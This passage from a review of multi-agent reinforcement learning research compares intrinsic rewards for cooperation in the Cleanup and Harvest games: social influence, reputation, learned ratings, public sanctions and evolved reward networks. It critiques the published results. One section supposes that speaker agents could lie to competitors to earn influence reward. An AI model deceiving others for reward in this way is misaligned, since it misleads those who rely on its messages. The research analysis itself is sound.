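In both designs, the training program needs access to other agents' networks. To avoid this, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a model of other agents, made of extra network layers that learn to predict the others' next actions from their latest actions and what the agent itself can see. The agent can then test alternative actions in its model and calculate its own influence reward. Because the model predicts the others' actions at the next step, no agent has to act first, and every agent can influence every other.

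This design doesn't need access to the other agents' networks or rewards, but it rewards agents for the influence their models predict, and those predictions may be wrong. To limit the errors, Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents only for influencing others they could see. They acknowledge that this might encourage agents to stay close together, but consider it reasonable because people also seek company.

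With the weights that worked best, the influence reward for the 0.37 nats in the earlier example would be about 0.23 points in Cleanup and 0.93 in Harvest, nearly as much as an apple in Harvest. Agents with the influence reward earned more than both selfish learners and agents that had the model but no reward for influence.

### How the scores compare

Jaques and colleagues list the final collective returns of their designs next to those of inequity aversion, the penalty for unequal rewards.

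| Design | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Direct influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three influence designs beat selfish learners in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. Direct influence and messages did better than inequity aversion in Harvest and worse in Cleanup, while the design with a model did the opposite. Jaques and colleagues' claim that their agents outperformed the earlier work is true only if we choose a different design for each game. The inequity-aversion scores may also come from two designs, since guilt worked in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

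The paper does not explain why the model helped so much less in Harvest. One possible reason is that agents must see each other to earn the influence reward. Agents that stay together may collect all the apples around them, which does lasting damage in Harvest but not in Cleanup.

The Harvest scores exclude the runs mentioned earlier, in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Excluding them probably lowers the scores, but it also hides how often training failed. With only five runs per design, even one exclusion matters. Jaques and colleagues checked their results in two other ways, by multiplying collective return by equality and by averaging over the five best settings instead of only the best one. The influence designs still outperformed the baselines in both checks.

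Agents rewarded for influence also learned slowly. Yang and colleagues compared the published learning curves for five-agent Cleanup and found that inequity-averse agents reached about 250 points after 160 million steps, while agents with the direct influence reward reached 200 after 300 million.

### Influence can also be harmful

The influence reward does not depend on whether the influenced agent benefits. In the earlier example, the agent earns 0.37 nats whether turning left leads its partner toward an apple or away from one. An agent could also influence others by blocking their path or driving them off with the fining beam. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be uncooperative, and that the result may depend on the game and on the balance between extrinsic and influence reward.

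Jaques and colleagues cite 2018 work by Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius that used a similar quantity to create a video-game character meant to be a good adversary. One of the character's goals was to maximize the mutual information between its own actions and the player's next state. In practice, this mostly made the character stay near the player.

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid the problem because a listener can ignore them. The listener learns its movements from extrinsic reward alone, so it should respond only to messages that help it earn more of that reward. A speaker that lied would lose its listeners and therefore its influence reward. The researchers add that this depends on agents interacting repeatedly, and that a speaker may not benefit from honesty in a single encounter.

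Even with repeated interaction, this argument applies to messages but not physical actions, because an agent cannot ignore another that is standing in its way. A message may also help the listener at the group's expense. In Harvest, an agent told where to find the last apple in a patch gains a point by eating it, but no more apples will grow there.

Listeners may also tolerate some lies. If messages about apples are true nine times out of ten, they can still be worth following, and the speaker earns the same influence reward for the false ones. In the best Cleanup setting, speakers had no other reason to lie, because extrinsic reward had no weight in training their messages. In Harvest, extrinsic reward had full weight, so a speaker could gain reward by misdirecting a competitor. Jaques and colleagues did not report such deception, but their results do not rule it out.

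The argument is also weaker if a designer trains agents to listen. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar measure of influence but applies it to the listener. Training encourages the listener to make its actions depend on all the messages it receives, so the speaker's messages have some effect and the speaker can learn to send useful ones. This may help communication get started, but it also gives the listener a reason to respond to messages that do not help it.

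### Independent tests

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, trained five agents in Cleanup and Harvest and gave all of them the influence reward, calculated with a model of other agents. In Cleanup, these agents did only slightly better than selfish learners and well below agents trained with Social Value Orientation. In Harvest, the three designs did not differ substantially.

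Xiang and colleagues also tested agents with a curiosity reward, which is larger when the agent's own predictions about its environment are wrong. This reward has nothing to do with other agents, yet it worked about as well as the influence reward in Cleanup. Part of the influence reward's benefit may therefore come from making agents explore more. The original experiments could not test this because none of their baselines had a non-social intrinsic reward.

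However, Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most 1 million steps, because they wanted methods that learn quickly. The original agents trained for hundreds of millions of steps with a different learning algorithm. The results are good evidence that the influence reward does not help much early in training, but it could still help later.

*Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined empowerment with curiosity and tested several designs in the same two games. The thesis found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards significantly changed the results. Heemskerk used PPO, a common learning algorithm, without tuning its settings, and PPO failed in Harvest, where other researchers have had some success. The negative result may therefore come from the learning algorithm.

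Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, used the influence reward as a baseline in two cooperative tasks. In one, two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall together, and in the other, they had to open doors with switches and meet in a particular room. Agents with the influence reward averaged 87 points in the box task and succeeded 25% of the time in the room task, compared with 147 points and 68% for Fayad and Ibrahim's method, which rewards an agent for helping others get closer to the returns they are aiming for. The agents had no conflict of interest in these tasks, so the results are evidence about whether influence helps agents find rare rewards, not whether it makes selfish agents cooperate.

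None of these tests repeated the original experiments at full length with the same algorithm. The public code for the games also does not show whether the original results can be reproduced. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, Eugene Vinitsky and Natasha Jaques first developed the code to recreate DeepMind environments that were not publicly available. It includes the model of other agents, but the published learning curves use untuned PPO. The documentation describes A3C, the algorithm behind the original results, as untested, and now recommends using Melting Pot instead of this code.

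### Rewarding influence that helps

An obvious remedy for harmful influence is to take its effects into account. *PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term that multiplies an agent's influence on another by the reward the other agent receives. One of its measures of influence is ln [p(a) / q(a)], where a is the action the other agent took. This is positive if the influencer made that action more likely and negative if less likely.

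In the earlier example, if the agent moves and its partner turns left, the value is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If the partner gains a point by turning left, the term adds 0.59 to the agent's reward (before weighting). If the partner instead receives a 50-point fine, the agent loses about 29. If the partner turns right despite the move, the value is −1.61, so a point for the partner reduces the agent's reward by 1.61. The term therefore rewards an agent for steering others toward reward and penalizes it for steering them away. But *PIMAEX* can also include the original influence reward, which rewards influence of any kind. The method is mainly meant to encourage exploration, and it can reward agents for leading others to unfamiliar situations.

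Two newer methods measure influence by its value to a team. *CARGO* (2026), designed for cooperative driving, first estimates how one vehicle affected another's next action. It then compares that action's value to the team with the average value of the actions the second vehicle might have taken. A vehicle gains reward for helping another do something useful and loses reward for encouraging something harmful.

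The original influence reward measures effects at most one step ahead, so it can miss those that take longer to appear. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a learned model to predict what will happen to an agent's teammates over several steps, both with the agent's actual action and with an alternative. The difference between the two predictions measures the agent's influence, and the method adjusts the reward according to how well the team is doing compared with expectations.

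These methods address the main objection but lose one of the original design's advantages, which was that agents that modeled others needed to see only what the others did. *PIMAEX*'s added term requires an agent to know what the others earn, and the two team methods need a measure of the team's success. Agents with a common goal already have such a measure, but in a social dilemma a designer would have to choose one. The obvious choice, collective return, could bring back the free riding and unequal outcomes seen with shared rewards.

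Some methods reward influence over the environment instead of over other agents. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encourages agents to concentrate their influence on the same important parts of the environment. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an agent's action with the alternatives, as Jaques and colleagues did, but rewards changes in the parts of the environment that respond directly to the agent. Both methods are designed for teams, so they do not directly address the conflict of interest in Cleanup or Harvest.

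Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai (2026) use the term "social influence" for a quite different method in *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)*. They extend a system in which agents reward each other with tokens. In the new version, agents also tell each other whether they are improving and penalize themselves for inequality. It outperformed the earlier token system in a four-agent test, but this is not evidence for the reward described here.

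*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards influence in both directions. Each agent earns reward when its actions affect what the other agent later observes, and when its actions depend on what it has observed of the other. An agent therefore has a reason to respond even without extrinsic reward. This may help two agents start interacting, but it removes the protection that Jaques and colleagues saw in voluntary listening, because an agent can now earn reward by following bad advice.

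*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) returns to the original idea of empowerment, rewarding agents for control over an agent's future. A selfish agent tries to increase its own control, while an altruistic one tries to increase another agent's. Unlike the influence reward, this can distinguish help from harm. In the box test, opening the box would increase the trapped agent's control over its future, and shutting the agent in again would reduce that control, even if both actions changed the agent's behavior equally.

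## Agents that care about reputation and public disapproval

An agent receives an influence reward for changing what another agent does next. Reputation has slower effects, because how an agent treats one partner can change how other partners treat it later. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways this can make cooperation beneficial. Under direct reciprocity, an agent cooperates with those who have cooperated with it, and under indirect reciprocity, with those who have cooperated with others.

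Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping another agent, which gains 5. If nobody sees the help, the helper ends up 1 point worse off. If a witness reports it, and the helper's next partner helps only agents with a good reputation, the helper receives 5 points from that partner's help, for a net gain of 4. The original recipient never has to return the favor, so this can work between agents that will not meet again.

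Researchers have tried letting agents learn the value of a good reputation on their own. They have also built a concern for reputation directly into the reward, as Hughes and colleagues did in 2025 to compare learning agents with people.

### A penalty for doing less than the group

The 2025 design draws on the theory of competitive altruism, according to which people try to appear more generous than those around them. A generous reputation may attract partners and allies later. It may also be good evidence of a person's qualities because it is hard to acquire, much as only a healthy peacock can grow a large tail.

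The formula has the same shape as the penalty for unequal rewards, but it compares work instead of earnings:

intrinsic reward = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c measures how much the agent has cleaned recently, and c̄ is the group's average. The α term penalizes an agent for contributing less than its peers. The β term penalizes it for contributing more, to represent the unpleasantness of being taken advantage of. Each agent had its own weights, with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling short of the average was about 15 times the penalty for exceeding it by the same amount.

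Like the reward traces used for inequity aversion, c is a decaying sum. It shrinks by 3% per step and rises by 1 whenever the agent cleans. Ten steps of cleaning in a row raise it from 0 to about 8.7, but it falls back below 2 after 50 steps without cleaning, so an agent must keep cleaning to keep c high.

Suppose one agent cleans and has a value of 10, while the other four have 0, so the average is 2. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, each of the four idle agents loses 5.4 points per step, while the cleaner loses 1.4. The penalty therefore gives the idle agents a much stronger reason to start cleaning than it gives the cleaner to stop. As with guilt, there is no penalty if nobody cleans, so some agents must first clean by accident.

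### People and agents at the same river

In the human experiment, 120 participants recruited through University College London's psychology department played Cleanup in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in each of two conditions, and half the groups began with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different color, and the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike, and the screen showed players only how much they had cleaned themselves. Participants received £15 plus half a penny for every point they scored.

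The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition, with 100 million steps of experience per agent. They divided each population into 24 groups and recorded seven episodes of each group. The averages were as follows.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, per group | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
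| Collective return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Human and agent scores are not comparable because people played episodes of 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 and their apples grew faster. But all the differences between conditions were statistically significant and went in the same direction for people and agents.

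In this game, anonymous groups of people did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as much. These results suggest a milder effect than Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. The effect was larger among the agents, whose anonymous groups did 71% as much cleaning and earned 56% as much.

Anonymous people may have kept cleaning because it sometimes got them more apples. The researchers counted players as cooperators if they cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode. When all five cooperated, each ate 372 apples on average, and when nobody did, each ate 110. A free rider among four cooperators ate 466, so the game has the incentive to defect called greed. But a lone cooperator ate 150, more than players did when everyone defected. The human version therefore lacks the incentive called fear, and even a selfish player may be better off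 cleaning if nobody else will.

### Turns instead of territories

A group can share the cleaning by dividing the river into territories or by taking turns. The territoriality score rises as players clean more separate areas. It was lower in the identifiable condition for both people and agents. The turn-taking score depends on the order in which players enter the river. It is 0 if one player makes every visit and 1 if four other visits always pass before anyone returns.

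If each visit were made by a randomly chosen player, with all five equally likely, the turn-taking score would average about 0.59. Identifiable agents scored 0.75, so they rotated far more than chance would produce. Identifiable people scored 0.62, only slightly above the random average, and neither people nor agents exceeded that average when anonymous. The claim that agents solved the problem by taking turns is therefore well supported, but the same claim about people is weaker.

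Groups that took turns more also earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for about 29% of the increase in returns from identifiability among people and 47% among agents. The analysis cannot rule out that some groups were more willing to clean, which would also have spread the cleaning among more players.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is common because it is easy to discover. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the river soon fills up and apples become scarce unless another agent goes to clean, so the cleaner's return is a reliable sign that it is time to clean. Learners have no such sign for territories, and five agents wandering at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate patches long enough to learn that this works.

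### What anonymity hides

The researchers do not claim that their model is the only kind that could reproduce the human results, or that concern for reputation is necessarily what makes people cooperate in Cleanup. An earlier account of the work, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), went further and presented the model as predicting where and when people would cooperate.

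The 2025 paper also argues that earlier designs would not predict the effect of anonymity, because inequity aversion and Social Value Orientation depend on how rewards are distributed, regardless of who receives them. But the reputation reward does not depend on identities either. Its formula uses only the group's average, which an agent could know without knowing who had cleaned. The reputation reward works less well in the anonymous condition because the agents have worse information.

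The two papers report the same test statistics but differ on what information agents had about cleaning. According to the 2025 version, the program added heavy noise to the cleaning figures. In McKee and colleagues' version, agents missed any cleaning done more than nine squares away. An agent in the orchard would then miss much of the cleaning at the river, underestimate the average and receive a smaller penalty. An inequity-averse agent with equally poor information about others' rewards might also cooperate less.

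On this second description, an agent's own cleaning still counts in full even when nobody can see it. The agent cleans less under anonymity because it can no longer observe the group's standard. People may instead have cleaned less because nobody could hold them to a standard. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 when identifiable and 1.8 when anonymous. However, anonymity also hid other players' cleaning, so the human experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

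It is also unclear how strong the agents' motive was. Hughes and colleagues say that after training, the penalty was small compared with the extrinsic reward and mainly nudged agents into discovering cleaning. But the published weights suggest a large penalty. In the identifiable condition, an average agent cleaned on about 84 of 1,000 steps, which gives an average c of 2.8. An agent that had not cleaned for a while would therefore lose about 7.6 points per step, while the average agent earned 0.12 points per step from the game. The published weights are consistent with a small penalty if the program scaled the penalty down before adding it to the reward. Otherwise, the agents were working mainly to avoid the penalty.

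### When a good name has to pay for itself

In the Cleanup model, agents do not treat another agent better because it has a good reputation. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, studied the opposite case, in which a reputation matters only if others act on it. Ten agents met in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent that helped lost 1 point and its partner gained b points. Each agent had a label, good or bad, that its partners could see.

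A central program updated the labels after each round, using a rule called stern judging. An agent is labeled good if it helps a good partner or refuses to help a bad one, and bad if it refuses to help a good partner or helps a bad one.

If everyone behaves this way and b = 5, an agent that refuses to help saves 1 point but gets a bad label, so its next partner withholds 5 points. Cooperation is stable, but so is universal defection, because giving up a point for a good label gains nothing if nobody pays attention to labels. The labels turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, with a cooperative equilibrium and a worse one in which everyone defects.

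Learners usually ended up defecting. At b = 5, stern judging produced hardly more cooperation than a useless labeling rule, although a model in which agents copy their more successful peers had predicted about 70% cooperation under the same conditions. Even at b = 10, the learners reached only about 40%. Early in training, agents act so erratically that a good label doesn't bring a reliable return, so they learn to defect before labels mean anything.

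Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies with b = 5. In one, they added agents with a fixed policy of helping only good partners. When these made up 20% of the population, the other agents reliably learned to do the same.

A rough calculation suggests why two fixed agents out of ten were enough. If all the other learners defect, a good label helps a learner only when its next partner is one of the fixed agents. With two fixed agents among nine possible partners, the label is worth 5 × 2/9, or about 1.1 points, slightly more than the one point the learner gives up to earn it. With one fixed agent, it is worth only about 0.6 points. The same 20% threshold held in populations of other sizes.

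The other remedy was an intrinsic reward that they call introspection. Each agent also receives the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself:

total reward = (1 − w) × payoff with the partner + w × payoff with the copy

The printed formula swaps the two weights, but the intended meaning is clear from the text. A cooperator gets 4 points from its copy, and a defector gets 0. If an agent treats its copy as it treats its partner, cooperation gains 4w and loses 1 − w, so it is better once w exceeds 0.2. The learners needed a much higher weight. The paper gives the best value as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another, and cooperation reached at most 75%.

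Agents were then willing to cooperate, but some helped partners labeled good while others helped partners labeled bad. The labels are only names for 1 and 0, so either custom can support cooperation if everyone follows it. However, agents with opposite customs keep refusing each other, and they cannot determine through introspection which custom to follow. Combining introspection with fixed agents, which made up 5% of the population, raised cooperation to at least 90%.

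Removing the central program made the task much harder. A randomly chosen third agent now judged each encounter and earned nothing for judging well. Even when fixed agents made up half the population, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised cooperation to 80%. Most of these populations came to judge helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the partner was, which is a simpler rule than stern judging.

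Introspection made cooperation attractive, and the labels then helped agents choose whom to cooperate with. The result supports combining reputations with intrinsic rewards, but it does not show that the added reward has to be about reputation, because introspection does not reward agents for having a good reputation.

### When agents misjudge the game

Orzan and colleagues used the same ideas in a setting where agents are unsure whether cooperation is worthwhile. Two agents have 4 coins each and can invest or keep them. The program multiplies their combined investment by a factor f and divides the result equally between them. At f = 1.5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both agents get 6 if both invest and 4 if neither does, while a lone investor gets 3 and its partner gets 7. At f = 3.5, investing is best whatever the other agent does, and at f = 0.5, keeping the coins is best.

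The agents trained on a range of such games and saw only a noisy version of f. This uncertainty made them cooperate less, even in games where cooperating was in their own interest. Stern judging and introspection each increased cooperation, both in those games and in the dilemmas. The labels did not change when f was below 1, so an agent could not lose its good reputation by refusing a bad investment.

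Labels helped here without an added reward, although they had done little in the study by Anastassacos and colleagues. In some of the training games, even selfish agents had a reason to cooperate, which could have made good labels informative before the agents learned to ignore them. The agents also used neural networks instead of the earlier study's simple tables, which may also explain the difference.

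### Learning how to rate others

Theorists devised stern judging, and a designer who does not know the right rule in advance cannot use it. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets agents learn how to judge. Its 400 agents sit on a grid, and each plays with its four neighbors. Each agent uses one network to decide whether to cooperate and another to rate each neighbor from 0 to 1.

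An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbors' ratings, and it determines how much of the agent's payoff counts in training:

training reward = [β + (1 − β)P] × extrinsic reward

Suppose β = 0.5, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 point, and exploiting a cooperator gives 1.3. An agent with four cooperative neighbors earns 4 points by cooperating and 5.2 by defecting. If the neighbors give cooperators an average rating of 0.75 and defectors 0, the training reward is 3.5 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting, so cooperation becomes the better choice. Oddly, though, when a cooperator is surrounded by defectors, its payoff is negative, and a better reputation makes that loss count for more.

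Ratings, like gifts, change a neighbor's behavior only after the neighbor has learned from them. Each agent therefore adjusts its ratings based on its payoffs after its neighbors have updated their policies, comparing its payoff from each neighbor with its average payoff from all of them. The printed formula sums these differences over all the neighbors, which always gives zero, so the program presumably handled each neighbor separately. Agents also lose reward for rating a neighbor differently from how others rate it.

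Ren and colleagues compared the full design with two simpler ones. In the table, T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and S is the payoff for being exploited. The payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

| Game | Agents see past actions only | Agents also learn ratings, but rewards are unchanged | Ratings affect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.1, S = −0.1) | 0% | 95% | 100% |
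| Harsher Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 1.3, S = −0.3) | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Chicken (T = 1.3, S = 0.3) | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| Stag Hunt (T = 0.7, S = −0.3) | 28% | 99% | 100% |

The percentages are levels of cooperation after training. When the temptation to defect was small, seeing the ratings was enough to sustain cooperation, but in the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma the ratings had to affect the agents' rewards. Agents met the same four neighbors at every step, so they were not relying on indirect reciprocity alone, because a low rating from a neighbor could be a response to how the agent had treated that neighbor.

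In the full design, cooperation fell at first, while agents were still judging each other poorly. They then learned to give defectors ratings close to 0, and cooperators survived in clusters that later spread. Agents were slower to reward good behavior than to penalize bad behavior. As T rose from 1.30 to 1.37 with S at −0.33, agents had more trouble recognizing cooperators, and cooperation could rise and then fade.

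In the tests, agents cooperated most when agreement on ratings had a small weight of 0.2. At T = 1.37, they cooperated least when it had a weight of 1. Neighbors can agree perfectly by giving everyone the same rating, but agents couldn't use those ratings to decide whom to trust.

### Punishing what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent systems* (Vinitsky and colleagues, 2023), agents can see all punishments, including those that do not involve them. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that sorts behavior into approved and disapproved. The agent then receives an intrinsic reward for punishing in line with the group. Unlike envious agents, which fine those that are ahead of them, these agents punish whatever others already punish, which Hughes and colleagues describe as a bandwagon effect.

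The reward for joining in addresses a weakness of voluntary punishment that economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Each punishment leaves the punisher worse off, while everyone benefits from the better behavior that follows, so selfish agents leave punishing to others. If the reward is large enough to make up for the punisher's loss, selfish agents no longer have a reason to hold back.

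But the same motive can keep almost any rule in place. In Cleanup, using the fining beam takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Suppose the first few fines happen to hit agents eating on the left side of the orchard, and the classifiers learn to label eating there as wrong. If an agent receives 2 points for joining in the punishment, it now gains a net 1 point by fining anyone who eats on the left. Each fine goes into the public record and reinforces that label.

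Agents that like apples also have a reason to obey. An apple is worth 1 point, so eating on the left loses points on average if the chance of a fine is above 2%. Agents also give up reward when they ignore violations, so no agent gains by being the only one to defy the custom. This is true whether or not the rule is useful. If the early fines had fallen on free riders, the same process would have produced a rule in favor of cleaning.

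Köster and colleagues (2022) found that a pointless rule can help a group learn a useful one. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, agents foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting it with the berries. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when eating them was taboo and other agents punished violators. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry raised the agents' returns further.

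The extra taboo on harmless food helped because it gave agents more practice at enforcing rules. As they became better at punishing violations, others had more reason to comply, including with the rule about poison. If the taboo on harmless food had been the only one, the group would have had the fines and lost meals without this benefit. The researchers chose the taboos themselves, so the experiment examines how agents learn to enforce rules, not where rules come from.

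A group can also enforce harmful rules. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) modeled agents that choose between roles, such as farmer and soldier, and learn which one earns the most. A table sets how much an agent in each role must pay or fine agents in every other role, although agents without recent earnings cannot pay anyone. They justify making these sanctions compulsory by assuming a further norm that requires everyone to follow the group's pattern of sanctions.

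Suppose foragers earn 10 points each and a cleaner earns nothing. If each of four foragers must give the cleaner 3 points, the cleaner ends up with 12 and each forager with 7. Self-interested learners will now take up cleaning. The same transfers for a useless role would attract them just as well, and Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that such sanctions can push learning in any direction. Their example is a norm that encourages farmers to become soldiers. This norm may save a group with dangerous neighbors, but it wastes labor in a group without them.

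### Approval without an audience

These rewards capture some familiar features of wanting approval. An agent with a reputation reward will do work that brings it no direct reward to avoid looking worse than its group. The standard it tries to meet depends on the other agents, so if they clean very little, a little cleaning is enough. With learned ratings, approval also depends on judges that have their own interests, can withhold approval, and must partly agree with each other.

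The reward formula for Cleanup largely leaves out the desire for status. People who want status try to stand out, and in the theory of competitive altruism behind the design, people gain from looking more generous than others. But under the formula, an agent that cleans more than average loses reward, so it does best by matching its peers. This difference may have been useful in practice. If agents were rewarded for exceeding the average, each would have a reason to clean more than the rest, and they might spend so long competing at the river that they ate few apples.

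The program that assigns the reputation reward counts cleaning directly, whether or not other agents see it. An agent therefore cannot improve its reputation, as people can, by pretending to work or by cleaning only when others are nearby. The designers also decided that cleaning earns a good reputation. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation, since every agent starts out with a shared standard that a real group would have to develop.

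Agents that learn from public punishment discover for themselves what their group disapproves of. But their intrinsic reward is for punishing in line with the group, not for being in good standing with it. They obey the group's rules because violations are penalized, so an agent that could break a rule unseen would have no reason to follow it.

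## Letting selection choose the social motive

In most of the designs so far, a researcher wrote down a social reward and tuned its weights by trial and error. A computer can also search for the reward function. It tries many candidates, trains agents on each, and keeps those whose agents do best on a separate measure, much as natural selection kept the appetites that helped animals survive.

### Rewards judged by their results

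Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea an exact form. They start with a learning agent, a set of possible reward functions and a range of environments. A fitness function F scores the agent's whole history h in an environment. The optimal reward function is then

r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h), when the agent learns from r

The agent never receives F. It learns from r alone, and r need not resemble F.

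In one experiment, an agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a value to every combination of hunger and thirst.

Agents rewarded only for eating did very poorly. The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, and large rewards for having just eaten. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04, although thirst was not part of the fitness score. Every function that beat the best food-only function penalized thirst. But when the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

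With unlimited time, the agent would also find the best policy for a food-only reward. The thirst penalty helps because the agent's lifetime is short and the penalty arrives long before the missed meals that thirst would cause. Hughes and colleagues made a similar argument about guilt and envy, which arrive before the shortage that the agent is helping to create.

A second experiment hid the food in boxes and, in one version, provided no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward practiced on empty boxes and ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn to open boxes.

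Singh and colleagues searched every function in their set, which is possible only if the set is small. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used an evolutionary algorithm instead. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) extended the theory to teams and looked for a separate reward function for each member. This could lead to better team performance than giving every member the team's reward.

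Members of a team share a goal, so it is clear what fitness should measure. In a social dilemma, a reward function may help the agent that has it and hurt the group, or the reverse, so the search needs a rule for whose success fitness should measure.

### A reward network inside an evolutionary loop

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tested several such rules in five-player Cleanup and Harvest. Their agents had a policy network, which chose actions, and a very small reward network, which produced the intrinsic reward. As in the inequity-aversion design, the reward network took in a trace of each player's recent extrinsic rewards, which here faded by 2.5% per step. If f is the list of all five traces, with the agent's own trace first, then

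intrinsic reward = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here w₁·f is a weighted sum of the five numbers. Evolution sets the weights w and v and the constants b. The formula can express a wide range of motives. For example, if w₁ subtracts the others' average from the agent's own trace and v₁ is negative, the first term is a form of guilt. The second term could add envy or reward the agent when others eat.

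Training combined fast learning with slow selection:

1. The program draws five policies from a population of 50 and has them play an episode of 1,000 steps. It runs 500 such games at once.
2. Each policy learns from its extrinsic reward plus the output of its reward network.
3. The program updates a running average of each agent's extrinsic return, which serves as its fitness.
4. Once an agent has had about 4 million steps of experience, it can take part in evolution. The program copies fitter agents in place of less fit ones and makes small random changes to some of the reward weights.

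A copy inherits both its parent's motive and what its parent has learned, so evolution here is faster than in nature, where offspring have to learn from scratch.

### Whose success counts

In the first scheme, every agent had its own reward network, the program matched agents at random, and each network survived or disappeared according to its own agent's return.

The second scheme kept individual networks but matched cooperators with cooperators. In Cleanup, the program ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode. In Harvest, it ranked them by how far their return fell below the group's average. It then put agents of similar rank in the same game.

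In the third scheme, matching was random again, but all five players in an episode used the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. The program selected reward networks on the group's total return but still selected policies on individual return.

| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators together | No better |
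| Individual | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Individual | Cooperators together | About as good as hand-built inequity aversion |
| Shared by the group | Random | About as good as hand-built inequity aversion |

A simple example suggests why individual networks failed under random matching. Suppose an agent that cleans gives up 20 apples, and its work adds 40 apples, which the five players share equally. The group gains 20 apples, but the cleaner gets back only 8 and ends up 12 worse off. If matching is random, cleaners and idlers can expect equally helpful partners, so idlers finish 12 apples ahead on average. A reward network that leads its agent to clean will therefore die out, even though every group with a cleaner does better.

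If cleaners meet only cleaners, each gets 5 × 8 − 20 = 20 apples, while idlers who meet only idlers get none, so selection on individual return now favors the motive to clean. With a shared network, the program compares whole groups. A network that makes all five agents clean scores 100, while one that makes none of them clean scores 0.

Matching cooperators together did not help agents without reward networks. Those agents could have benefited from cleaning alongside other cooperators, but they had to learn this from their own extrinsic rewards, and in any one episode, going to the orchard brings more reward. The reward network gave agents a motive to clean that selection could preserve.

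The shared scheme made two changes at once. It gave the agents a common motive, and it judged that motive by the group's return. In the example, either change would be enough on its own. A cleaner's own network would spread if the program credited it with the 20 apples its group gains, and a shared network would spread even if the program scored it on one randomly chosen player. Wang and colleagues did not test the changes separately or compare their evolved rewards with training each agent on the group's total.

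A forward-looking version gave the reward network each player's expected future reward instead of its recent rewards. Agents trained with it did better than agents without reward networks when the group shared a network, but it was generally worse and less stable than the backward-looking version. The forecasts came from the agents' critics, which are poor early in training, so the reward network had little useful input until the critics improved.

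### Different weights for different games

In Cleanup, one of the two output weights, v₁ and v₂, evolved to nearly zero in the best shared networks, so their output depended mostly on a single term. In Harvest, both weights became large, with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that Cleanup needed only a simple motive, in which an agent finds it rewarding when others receive reward. Harvest may have needed a more complex motive that also discouraged overeating.

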